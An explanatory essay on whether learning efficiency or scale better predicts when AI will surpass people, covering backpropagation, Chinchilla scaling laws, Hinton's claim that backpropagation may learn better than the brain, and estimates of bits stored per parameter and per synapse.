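# Does learning efficiency or scale better predict when AI will surpass people?

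## What does it mean to say that efficiency, not scale, decides when AI surpasses people?

A learner is more efficient the less data, size or computation it needs to reach a given level of skill. Scale is how much of these its developer provides. Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved through both, and forecasters disagree about which better predicts when it will surpass people. Some base their forecasts on the growth of computing power. Others think the date depends on the quality of the learning algorithm, and that a machine that learns badly will fall short of people however large it grows.

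### How a neural network learns

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies the numbers that arrive from other units by the weights of the connections, adds up the results and passes on a function of the sum. A weight is one of the network's parameters, or adjustable numbers, and is loosely comparable to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two brain cells. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The parameters start out random, and a procedure called a learning rule adjusts them in response to experience.

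A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network acquires grammar and broad knowledge of the world by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adapt it to particular uses with much smaller sets of chosen examples. Much of the later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the network tries an answer or an action, receives a reward if it succeeds (for example, if its computer program passes its tests), and becomes more likely to repeat the successful behaviour. Some reinforcement learners also build a world model,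 a learned simulator of their environment in which they can plan or practise.

Nearly all of this depends on backpropagation, the method that computes how much each parameter contributed to an error, so that all of them can change at once. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the procedure for networks with "hidden" units between input and output. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has just two weights, and is enough to show how it works. (The example omits the units' non-linear function, to keep the arithmetic plain.)

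Let the input be 2 and the first weight 0.5. The hidden unit then has the value 2 × 0.5 = 1. Let the second weight be 3, so that the output is 1 × 3 = 3. The correct answer is 5. Rumelhart and colleagues measure error as half the squared difference, which here is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2. That is the forward pass. The backward pass starts from the output and finds, for each quantity in turn, how fast the error would change if that quantity rose:

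- For the output, the rate is 3 − 5 = −2. The minus sign means that a higher output would lower the error.
- For the second weight, it is −2 times the hidden unit's value of 1, or −2.
- For the hidden unit, it is −2 times the second weight of 3, or −6.
- For the first weight, it is −6 times the input of 2, or −12.

Each weight now moves slightly in the direction that lowers the error, here by 0.01 times its rate. The first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62 and the second from 3 to 3.02. On the next forward pass, the output is 2 × 0.62 × 3.02, or about 3.74, and the error drops from 2 to 0.79. Training repeats this process an enormous number of times with different examples.

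A cruder way to get the same rates is to nudge one weight, run the network again and measure how the error changes. This takes one extra run per weight, so GPT-3 would need 175 billion extra runs for every correction. Backpropagation gets every rate from a single backward pass, because the figure for a hidden unit can be reused for all the weights that feed into it. Rumelhart and colleagues called their procedure "not a plausible model of learning in brains", which leaves open whether the brain's method is better or worse. Geoffrey Hinton, one of those colleagues, now argues that backpropagation may be a better algorithm than the brain's.

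### Computation and the scaling law

Backpropagation also sets the price of training, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked it out per token. The forward pass takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a network with N parameters and D training tokens, training computation C is therefore roughly:

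C ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer networks use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for them N counts only that fraction.

What does the computation buy? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. A formula of this kind, which relates a model's prediction error to its parameters, data or computation, is a scaling law. Theirs is:

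L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of scale removes it. A/N^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited amount of data. E, A, B, a and b are constants found by fitting the curve to training runs.

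The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.82 for the text itself, plus 0.08 for limited parameters and 0.08 for limited data, which comes to about 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with a similar amount of compute, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.00, with 0.05 from limited parameters and 0.13 from limited data. Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, at a quarter of the size. Under the corrected formula, the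 best use of a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter.

Because the exponents are small, large increases in scale bring only modest gains. Doubling the data removes only about 22% of the data penalty, and halving the penalty takes between six and seven times as much data.

The Chinchilla formula fits the data well but can be improved. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the method in several ways and confirmed that finding. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula, in which parameters and data interact instead of contributing separate penalties, and it mostly predicts training runs with smaller errors. The Chinchilla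 formula also predicts loss, and nobody has a comparably good formula for converting loss into the ability to do a person's job.

### Three kinds of efficiency

"Efficient" can mean three things here, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Sample efficiency, sometimes called data efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Parameter efficiency is how much knowledge or skill a system holds for each adjustable connection. Compute efficiency is how little training computation a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

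Two hypothetical language models show how efficiency and scale can vary separately. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, both would reach a loss of about 2.40, so they are equally good on that measure.

| | Large learner | Small learner | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion | 1 billion | Small learner, 20 times |
| Training tokens | 10 billion | 70 billion | Large learner, 7 times |
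| Training computation | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Small learner, about 3 times |

The large learner is the better design when data is scarce, and the small one is better when chips or memory are scarce. Schmidt and colleagues similarly argue that, in practice, improving the use of data, memory or computation often just moves the bottleneck to one of the others.

Both learners follow the same formula with the same constants, so neither has the better algorithm. The large one needs a seventh of the data purely because it is large. Kaplan and colleagues reported this effect in 2020, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it among their main findings. If a child learns something from less data than a machine does, the child's brain may likewise just have more connections, or it may have a better learning rule or a better prior. A prior is whatever a learner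 already assumes or knows before it meets a new task. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours already knows what a road is.

In the formula, scaling up raises only N and D, while a better algorithm changes the constants so that the same parameters and data give a lower loss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, measures both in terms of training computation. It defines software progress as how far the computation needed to reach a fixed ability falls each year, whether through better algorithms or better data. Algorithmic progress strictly means the part from architectures and training methods alone, though many sources use the phrase for the whole. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed. Effective compute is actual training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference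 date, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient counts as 10²⁵.

Scale-dependent improvements complicate the conversion. These are innovations whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more computation. One might cut the compute needed by a factor of six in a small experiment and by a factor of thousands in a very large run. The larger reduction depends on both efficiency and scale, so any division of credit between them is somewhat arbitrary.

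### Two ways to forecast

A forecaster who relies on scale picks an amount of training computation that might be enough for human-level AI, then projects when computation will grow to that amount. Efficiency acts as a multiplier in this method. If software progress continues at a steady rate, effective compute grows faster than the stock of chips and the forecast date moves closer. The method is attractive because computation can be measured and its effects have been regular. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends in loss across more than six orders of magnitude. But the threshold is largely guesswork, and forecasters must also assume that the present curve leads to human-level ability at all.

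Bouchard (2025) rejects that assumption in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. He argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, and that a large stock of skills acquired inefficiently does not amount to it. On this view, adding computation to current methods will not be enough, and the date when AI surpasses people depends on when someone finds a method that learns more efficiently.

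People who stress efficiency disagree about how soon AI will surpass people, though they all start from the gap in data. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also thinks the brain learns from far less data, guesses that human-level AI could train on something like a single consumer graphics card. He bases this guess mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does. Bouchard instead takes the gap to mean that such AI is far away, because nobody knows how to close it.

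These readings are partly compatible, since both can be right that known methods fall short. They differ on how long it will take to discover a better algorithm and how much computation that algorithm will use. We can't determine either from the gap in data. The brain proves that learning from little data is possible, but we can't infer from it when researchers will work out how. Learning from less data also doesn't necessarily take less computation. The large learner in the table used a seventh of the data and nearly three times the computation, and a system that practises at length inside a world model could use even more computation relative to its data.

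### What "surpass" can mean

The disagreement is partly about what "surpass" means. In the narrowest sense, AI surpasses people on one task, such as chess, when it performs that task better than they do, however much practice it needed. When a task is easy to practise repeatedly and success is easy to check, even a very inefficient learner can surpass people by practising for the equivalent of many human lifetimes.

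A second meaning is that AI can do most paid work as well as people can, at a cost employers will accept. Patel's essay gives the best reason to doubt that this requires human-like learning. Developers can bring common tasks into the training data and spread the cost of one training run over billions of sessions. A model can therefore be profitable even if it has to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer, which would make a person a hopeless investment. But jobs differ in how often they involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel says software engineers face such problems daily, and he would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than when he wrote.

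In the most demanding sense, AI surpasses people at learning new things, becoming competent at an unfamiliar skill with no more experience than a person would need. This is close to what Bouchard means by general intelligence. Whether a model meets this standard depends on what counts as experience. Language models can do in-context learning, which means picking up a task from material in the prompt with no change to the parameters. A model can look as quick as a person if only the examples in the prompt count as experience, but it looks very slow if the trillions of tokens of pretraining that made this possible are included.

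Whether efficiency decides the date depends on what "surpass" means. If it means learning new things better than people do, the claim is nearly true by definition, because that is a test of sample efficiency. For a single task that is easy to practice, the claim is mostly wrong. For paid work, it is an open empirical question, and a forecaster can without contradiction expect AI to do most office work within a few years but to learn like a person only much later.

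The meanings may also not stay separate. Patel says the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that works, scaling up inefficient learners will have produced a more efficient learning algorithm.

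## Why does Hinton think backpropagation may learn better than the brain?

Patel, Byrnes and Bouchard all start from sample efficiency, where people look like much better learners than machines because they need far less data. Geoffrey Hinton starts from parameter efficiency, or how much a learner knows for its size. He spent most of his career trying to work out how the brain learns, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Since 2023 he has argued that machines may have the better learning method, because they know so much with relatively few parameters.

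### The argument

Hinton gave a short version on American television, in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The interviewer, Scott Pelley, put it to him that AI systems are better at learning than the human mind. "I think they may be, yes," Hinton said. A chatbot has far fewer connections than a brain and yet knows far more, which suggested to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". With his view of the future added, the argument runs:

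1. The biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, and a human brain has about 100 trillion.
2. A chatbot nevertheless knows far more than any one person.
3. So a chatbot holds far more knowledge per connection.
4. The likely reason is that backpropagation puts knowledge into connections better than the brain's learning rule does.
5. Digital systems that learn this well will surpass people.

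The two starting claims, about connections and about knowledge, are empirical. The counts of connections are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but a hundredfold gap is large enough to allow for that error. The claim about knowledge is much vaguer. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said at a conference in May 2023 that models know a thousand times as much as a person. This is hard to check because there is no agreed way to count what a person knows. A chatbot surely has more of the facts that people write down, but much less of what a carpenter knows about planing a board. Researchers can measure how many facts a network stores per parameter, but they have only indirect estimates for synapses.

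Knowledge per connection then follows by division. The remaining two steps are inferences, and Hinton's "may" and "suggests" show that he knows it.

### A change of mind in 2023

For decades Hinton held nearly the opposite view. In *Making Things Think*, Giacaglia quotes him as saying he was always convinced that AI would work only if it did "the computation in a way similar to the human brain". On that view, the brain has the better algorithm, and researchers make progress by discovering it.

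Hinton never thought backpropagation was biologically impossible. In a conversation that AIhub published, he argued that if a stem cell can become an eyeball or a tooth, it can surely become something that does backpropagation. But he was beginning to think the brain uses another method, and until 2023 he assumed this other method was better.

The new chatbots helped change Hinton's mind. Brown reports that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, but now saw systems such as GPT-4 starting to do commonsense reasoning with far fewer connections than the brain has. In May 2023, Fortune quoted him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. In a later lecture in Dublin, which Analytics India Magazine covered, he said he had "stopped believing that if you make them more like brains, they'll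 get better".

On StarTalk in February 2026, Hinton gave a slightly different account of what had alarmed him. He said it was the idea that digital intelligence might simply be better than the analog kind people have (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). Being digital and learning by backpropagation are separate properties, and he draws on both to argue that AI may learn better than the brain.

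### Does knowing more mean learning better?

Hinton's argument is weakest where he infers a better learning rule from more knowledge per connection. How much a system knows depends on how much material it has learned from as well as on how well it learns. A student who has read a thousand textbooks will usually know more than one who has read ten, even if the first has a worse method of study.

The model in the table learns from about 100,000 times as many tokens as a person. The table uses Hinton's figures for connections and knowledge, Patel's estimate of 200 million tokens for a person, and 20 trillion tokens for the model, which is near the low end of Patel's range for leading models.

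| | Adult | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Language experience | 200 million tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Knowledge (adult = 1) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Knowledge per connection (adult = 1) | 1 | 100,000 |
| Knowledge per token (adult = 1) | 1 | 0.01 |

The same facts make the chatbot 100,000 times better by one measure and 100 times worse by the other, knowledge per token. To match a person on knowledge per token, it would have to know 100,000 times as much. These numbers are very rough, partly because they leave out everything a person learns by sight and touch. They also make the chatbot look worse by counting all of its last trillion tokens, which repeat much of what it had already read. But they are enough to show that knowing more doesn't imply learning better.

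A brain with far more connections than its experience can fill will store little knowledge per connection, however well it learns. The brain's low score per connection may therefore not come from a flaw in its learning rule.

Hinton's own history of backpropagation also suggests that the learning rule alone can't explain why chatbots hold so much more knowledge than early networks, which were trained with the same rule. In the 1980s and early 1990s, those networks were good at reading handwritten numbers, and at one point they read the amounts on about 10% of the cheques in North America, but they could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Hinton told Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that they needed a million times as much data and a million times as much computing power, "and then it worked very well". He said there were other technical advances, but the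 increases in data and computing power were the main ones.

Backpropagation made the extra scale usable, since Hinton estimates that a network that learned by adjusting one connection at a time would need billions of years to recognise birds. But that has no bearing on whether backpropagation is better than the brain's learning rule.

Hinton's argument is valid only if he also assumes that a brain with only a trillion connections, given the same 20 trillion tokens, would end up knowing less than the chatbot. Nobody can test this on a person, because reading that many tokens would take about two million years at the rate implied by Patel's estimate.

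### Two regimes

Hinton himself now gives much the same reason for caution. In 2023 he told Pelley that AIs may be better at learning than people. When co-host Gary O'Reilly later asked him on StarTalk whether they were, he answered that AIs are "solving a slightly different problem from us".

A person lives for two or three billion seconds and has about 100 trillion connections in the brain, or roughly 50,000 for every second of life. A network with a trillion connections trained on 20 trillion tokens has 20 tokens for every connection. The brain therefore has many connections but little experience, so it has to learn as much as it can from each experience. The network has to fit a lot of experience into relatively few connections, which Hinton thinks backpropagation is extremely good at. This difference is one reason he suspects that the brain uses some other method.

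Developers deliberately train their networks on a lot of text relative to the number of connections, because text has been cheap and the corrected Chinchilla formula favours that ratio. A child can't add another trillion words to the language they learn from.

The claim that backpropagation learns better than the brain can mean two things. The modest version is that backpropagation is better at fitting a huge amount of experience into few connections. The bold version is that it would also beat the brain's learning rule given many connections and little experience, as the brain has. The two-regimes account supports only the modest version, and Hinton more or less concedes this. He told Mounk that the brain might have another way of working out how to change its connections, and that this "might let you learn faster".

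One way to test the bold claim would be to build a network with 100 trillion connections, train it by backpropagation on what a child sees and hears, and compare it with the child. If the network did worse, the result would be ambiguous, because the child's brain starts with a prior from evolution and the network starts from random numbers. Hinton gives this prior little weight, at least for language. He pointed out to Mounk that language models begin with no innate knowledge of language and end up knowing grammar extremely well. But they are trained on trillions of tokens. Their success proves that a learner with that much text can do without innate knowledge, but not that a child could do without it on 200 million tokens.

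The reverse test would be to run the brain's learning rule on a chatbot's connections and data. This is impossible for now because nobody knows what the brain's rule is.

The modest claim is still important, because if developers can keep supplying experience, their systems never need to be good at the brain's problem. Hinton expects them to manage this by having the systems generate their own data, as AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, already does without any human games. One network in it evaluates positions and another suggests moves. The program plays out what might follow each suggestion, and when a move keeps leading to defeat, training corrects the network that suggested it.

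Hinton thinks language models can do something similar with beliefs. A model could reason from its beliefs to a conclusion, find that the conclusion contradicts another belief, and revise one or the other. He told Mounk that this is currently a more promising way to deal with the data shortage than finding the brain's method. He also said that it works very well in "closed worlds" such as chess and mathematics. It seems much harder elsewhere. A chess game has a definite result, whereas a contradiction between two beliefs doesn't show which is false, and a consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong.

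Language models may also need so much data partly because they learn from text. Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that language models build primitive world models from text alone, but that this is inefficient. He said a system that could see objects and pick them up would learn about the world much more efficiently. So a network's sample efficiency depends on the kind of data it is trained on, even if the learning rule stays the same.

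### Fast learning and shared learning

Besides his argument about how much a connection holds, Hinton often makes two other points in the machines' favour, one of which is the speed of in-context learning. That speed depends on what a model learned in pretraining, so it is weak evidence about backpropagation itself. A fair comparison also requires testing models and people on the same unfamiliar task.

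Hinton also argues that identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said at the May 2023 conference. By contrast, he said, a person who knows quantum mechanics can teach it to someone else only through a long and painful process.

To pool what they learn, a thousand identical copies of a model each read a different batch of text. Each copy uses backpropagation to compute a change to each of its parameters. The copies then average these changes and all apply the average, so they stay identical and each learns from all the text. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, and the strength of a synapse in one brain would be useless in another. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the student has to change their own connections in response.

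Sending a model's parameters over a network is much faster than conveying the same amount of information by speech. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 per token in natural-logarithm units, or about 2.8 bits. A 20-word sentence is about 27 tokens, so it carries about 75 bits of information to a reader who predicts text as well as Chinchilla does. At 150 words a minute, a speaker conveys about 10 bits a second. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each contain 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 billion bits a second can send them in 40 seconds, while a person speaking without a break would need about 50,000 years.

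That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits aren't knowledge. A set of parameter changes can't contain more information about the world than the text it came from. A million tokens of text contain about 2.8 million bits, and a person could read them aloud in about 83 hours. When one copy reads that text and shares its parameter changes, the other copies don't have to read and learn it themselves. If a thousand copies each read a million different tokens, every copy gets the benefit of a billion. A person would have to listen day and night for more than nine years to hear that much.

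Pooling doesn't improve sample efficiency, though, because the network learns no more from each token. If the copies use batches of the same size and average their changes after every step, the result is the same as if one network had read all thousand batches before changing its parameters once. The copies still read a billion tokens in total, but they finish sooner, which makes copying a very powerful way to add scale.

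### Mortal computation

Copying is also an advantage of digital hardware, whatever the learning rule. Any rule that runs on a digital computer produces a list of numbers, which an engineer can load onto another machine. This would be true of the crude nudging method, and of the brain's own rule if someone discovered it and ran it on chips.

Hinton calls the alternative "mortal computation", in which the knowledge belongs to one particular piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which proposes a way to train networks without backpropagation, explains that a mortal system's program can't be copied onto millions of other machines in the ordinary way, but that giving up this ability could save a great deal of energy. Brains are mortal in this sense, but language models aren't. Hinton said on StarTalk that someone could destroy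 all the hardware a language model runs on, build new hardware that follows the same instructions, and restore the model by loading its saved parameters.

The one real link between the two advantages is digital hardware, which makes copies possible and backpropagation easy. Backpropagation needs the exact strength of every connection, and a digital computer has those numbers available, while a brain or an analog chip may not. But a digital system could have a worse learning rule than the brain and still surpass it, simply because thousands of copies can share the work.

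### From the learning rule to a forecast

The conclusion that digital systems will surpass people therefore doesn't depend on backpropagation being the better rule. A fairly good rule might be enough, given copying and enough data. Hinton's recent forecasts have other grounds. In December 2025 he told Zhao that the money and talented people pouring into AI would probably bring superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people, even sooner than he had expected, although GPT-5, OpenAI's main release that year, had disappointed him. On StarTalk two months later, he called it an open question whether the gains from bigger networks and more data were petering out.

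By November 2026 Hinton had shortened his timeline again. In 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with the American broadcaster PBS, he said he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away. After talking to people inside the big technology companies, he thought it might arrive within the next few years. He added that AI systems had begun to make themselves smarter, which researchers used to do by changing the networks' structure and the way they learn. If that continues, machines may surpass people using a different learning rule from the one he compared with the brain in 2023.

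## Do neural networks hold more knowledge per connection than brains?

Hinton's figures imply that a chatbot holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person, but they depend on his guess that it knows a thousand times as much overall. Researchers have since measured how much information language models store per parameter. For people, estimates based on memory tests and estimates based on synapse sizes differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

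All these estimates are in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so storing a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

### What a parameter holds

Nobody can list all the facts in a commercial chatbot's training text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, which let them calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits, a university chosen from 300 carries 8.2 bits, and all five attributes together carry about 47 bits. They wrote the facts as English sentences, trained language models from scratch on those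 sentences alone, and used the models' accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits they had stored.

Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters can hold roughly four million of the biographies, and can use the facts in them to answer questions, not just recite the sentences. But reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the networks stored only 1 bit per parameter.

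Irrelevant text cut capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of two.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure with a different test. They trained networks on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. A memorised string can be written in fewer bits with the network's help, and the number of bits saved measures how much the network has stored. The total rose as they added more strings, then levelled off. Their largest network in this test had 6.86 million parameters and levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter.

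The headline figure is 3.6 bits per parameter. The average across the 16 network shapes was 3.51 bits when each parameter was stored as a 16-bit number and 3.83 when it was stored as a 32-bit number. Doubling the storage for each parameter therefore increased the information it held by only 9%.

The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures are both sound, but they measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted any memorised detail, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts a model had picked out of varied sentences, which is closer to what Hinton means by knowledge. The figure also depends on what the network is memorising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that very small networks stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter when they memorised random labels in a version of the Morris test.

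### What a person remembers

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory from memory tests rather than synapse counts. Merkle (1988) explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. To correct for guessing, he often compared people who had studied the material with people who hadn't. He then converted the difference in their scores into bits and divided it by the study time.

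The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime. Merkle thinks the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out motor skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer was also careful to limit his claim, titling a follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

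### What a synapse could hold

Bigger synapses are generally stronger, so researchers can use their sizes to estimate how much information synapses can store. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. In a few places, one nerve fibre made two synapses onto the same branch of the same receiving cell. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so they should be the same size if experience sets synaptic strength precisely.

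The paired synapses were nearly the same size. Across 17 pairs, some from two other animals, the typical variation within a pair was about 8%. The largest synapses in the block were 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range fits 26 sizes, each about a sixth larger than the last, if an observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

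*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same block of tissue with a method that doesn't depend on the 69% threshold, and found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it isn't independent evidence, because the tissue was the same and the new analysis used only ten pairs. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) found only 2 bits per synapse in a neighbouring region, rising to 3 bits within half an hour of strong stimulation.

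All these figures describe how much a synapse can store, not how much of that capacity the brain uses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that someone who could inspect every synapse directly could read out the full amount, but a brain has to recover memories from the firing of its cells. In April 2026, *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reported that there was still no framework for measuring what a network's connections store, and proposed one for a simple type of network.

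Neural networks also store less than their capacity, and researchers can measure both amounts. A 16-bit parameter can store 16 bits but holds 2 to 4. The 4.7 bits per synapse is a capacity, so it is comparable to the 16 bits, while Landauer's estimate of stored information is comparable to the 2 to 4.

### The ratio

A network with a trillion parameters at 2 bits each holds 2 trillion bits. Landauer's billion bits, spread over 100 trillion synapses, come to 0.00001 bits per synapse. On these figures, the network holds 2,000 times as much in total and 200,000 times as much per connection, which is fairly close to Hinton's guess.

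But the network may hold less than its capacity of 2 trillion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A leading chatbot surely knows a lot that is in neither, but much of it appears too rarely in the training text for the network to store it at 2 bits per parameter. The table shows how the ratio changes with the amount stored and with other assumptions.

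| What the network holds | What the brain holds | Network's bits per connection, relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 1 billion bits | 360,000 |
| 2 bits per parameter | 1 billion bits | 200,000 |
| 1 bit per parameter (rarer facts) | 1 billion bits | 100,000 |
| 14 billion bits in total | 1 billion bits | 1,400 |
| 2 bits per parameter | 1 billion bits, in 1% of its synapses | 2,000 |
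| 14 billion bits in total | 10 billion bits, in 1% of its synapses | 1.4 |
| 16 bits of room per parameter | 4.7 bits of room per synapse | 3.4 |
| 2 bits per parameter | 4.7 bits of room per synapse | 0.4 |

The last row, where the brain comes out ahead, compares what a network stores with what a brain could store. If we compare what each actually stores, the network holds more per connection, by a factor of anywhere from barely above one to several hundred thousand. The number of synapses is uncertain too. Merkle cites estimates from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which could move the ratios tenfold in either direction.

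### Is a synapse a parameter?

Comparing knowledge per connection makes sense only if a synapse and a parameter do comparable jobs. A synapse is less reliable. It often fails to transmit a signal, and Bartol and colleagues calculate that it would have to average its activity over several minutes to set its size as precisely as they observed. But a synapse can also do more than a parameter, because its response changes over short bursts of signals. A brain can also grow new synapses in new places, so the wiring itself stores information, whereas training a standard language model changes only the strengths of its connections, not which connections exist.

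Byrnes objects to treating a brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters. He grants that the idea is coherent and would explain both why people learn from less data and why machines haven't caught up. But he thinks it is wrong, partly because the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model, and partly because the brain keeps learning throughout life. If he is right, we can learn little about either system from the hundredfold difference in connections.

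Another objection is that a brain does much more than remember facts. Large parts of it handle sight, touch, balance and movement, while a language model has no body to control. Nobody knows what share of synapses stores the kind of knowledge Landauer measured. The table uses 1% as an illustration, which cuts the advantage by a factor of 100.

Counting bits of stored fact also leaves out skill, such as a programmer's ability to find a bug. A network that memorises more may also understand less. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each passage and learned more of the general patterns that make a model useful on text it has never seen.

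One objection is that brains may give up storage capacity to learn quickly. A brain has to keep storing new experiences without erasing old ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyzes this problem for simple synapses with only two strengths. If every synapse changed with every experience, new memories would soon overwrite old ones, so it is better for only a small fraction to change each time. Even with the best settings, the information stored grows only with the square root of the number of synapses. A hundred times as many synapses would store ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per synapse.

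Real synapses have more than two strengths, so we can't use this model to estimate the size of the effect in a brain. Parts of the brain may also work differently from one another. *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2013) starts from the theory that the hippocampus records an event in one go and the cortex learns it slowly through repetition. But the results from language models fit a trade-off. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed 1,000 exposures to store 2 bits per parameter, while a person can remember news after hearing it once. Developers may get some of a network's high parameter efficiency by accepting low sample efficiency.

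Hinton's side has a good reply to most of these objections. Memory tests are the only direct evidence of what people know, and on that evidence the network holds far more per connection. If each synapse can store several bits, the small amount people can report is even more striking. Landauer's tests also included pictures and music, which people retained at the same rate as words, so the tests did not favour machines by relying on verbal memory.

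The reply also holds under a much more generous estimate of human memory. Speech carries about 10 bits a second, so someone who listened during every waking second of a long life and forgot nothing would take in about 20 billion bits, or 0.0002 bits per synapse. A full network would still hold 10,000 times as much per connection.

Hinton's premise is probably right for facts that people can report, though his ratio could be far too high. There are no measurements of what else a brain stores, so the comparison can't be extended beyond those facts.

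### Fewer parameters for the same ability

Skill per parameter is easier to track over time than to compare with a brain, and it has been rising quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of it called capability density. The researchers trained six small reference models and used them, along with some larger existing models, to fit a curve from size to benchmark scores. They used the curve to estimate how many parameters the reference design would need to match another model's score after training on a trillion tokens. That number divided by the other model's actual parameter count is its density. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 does as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

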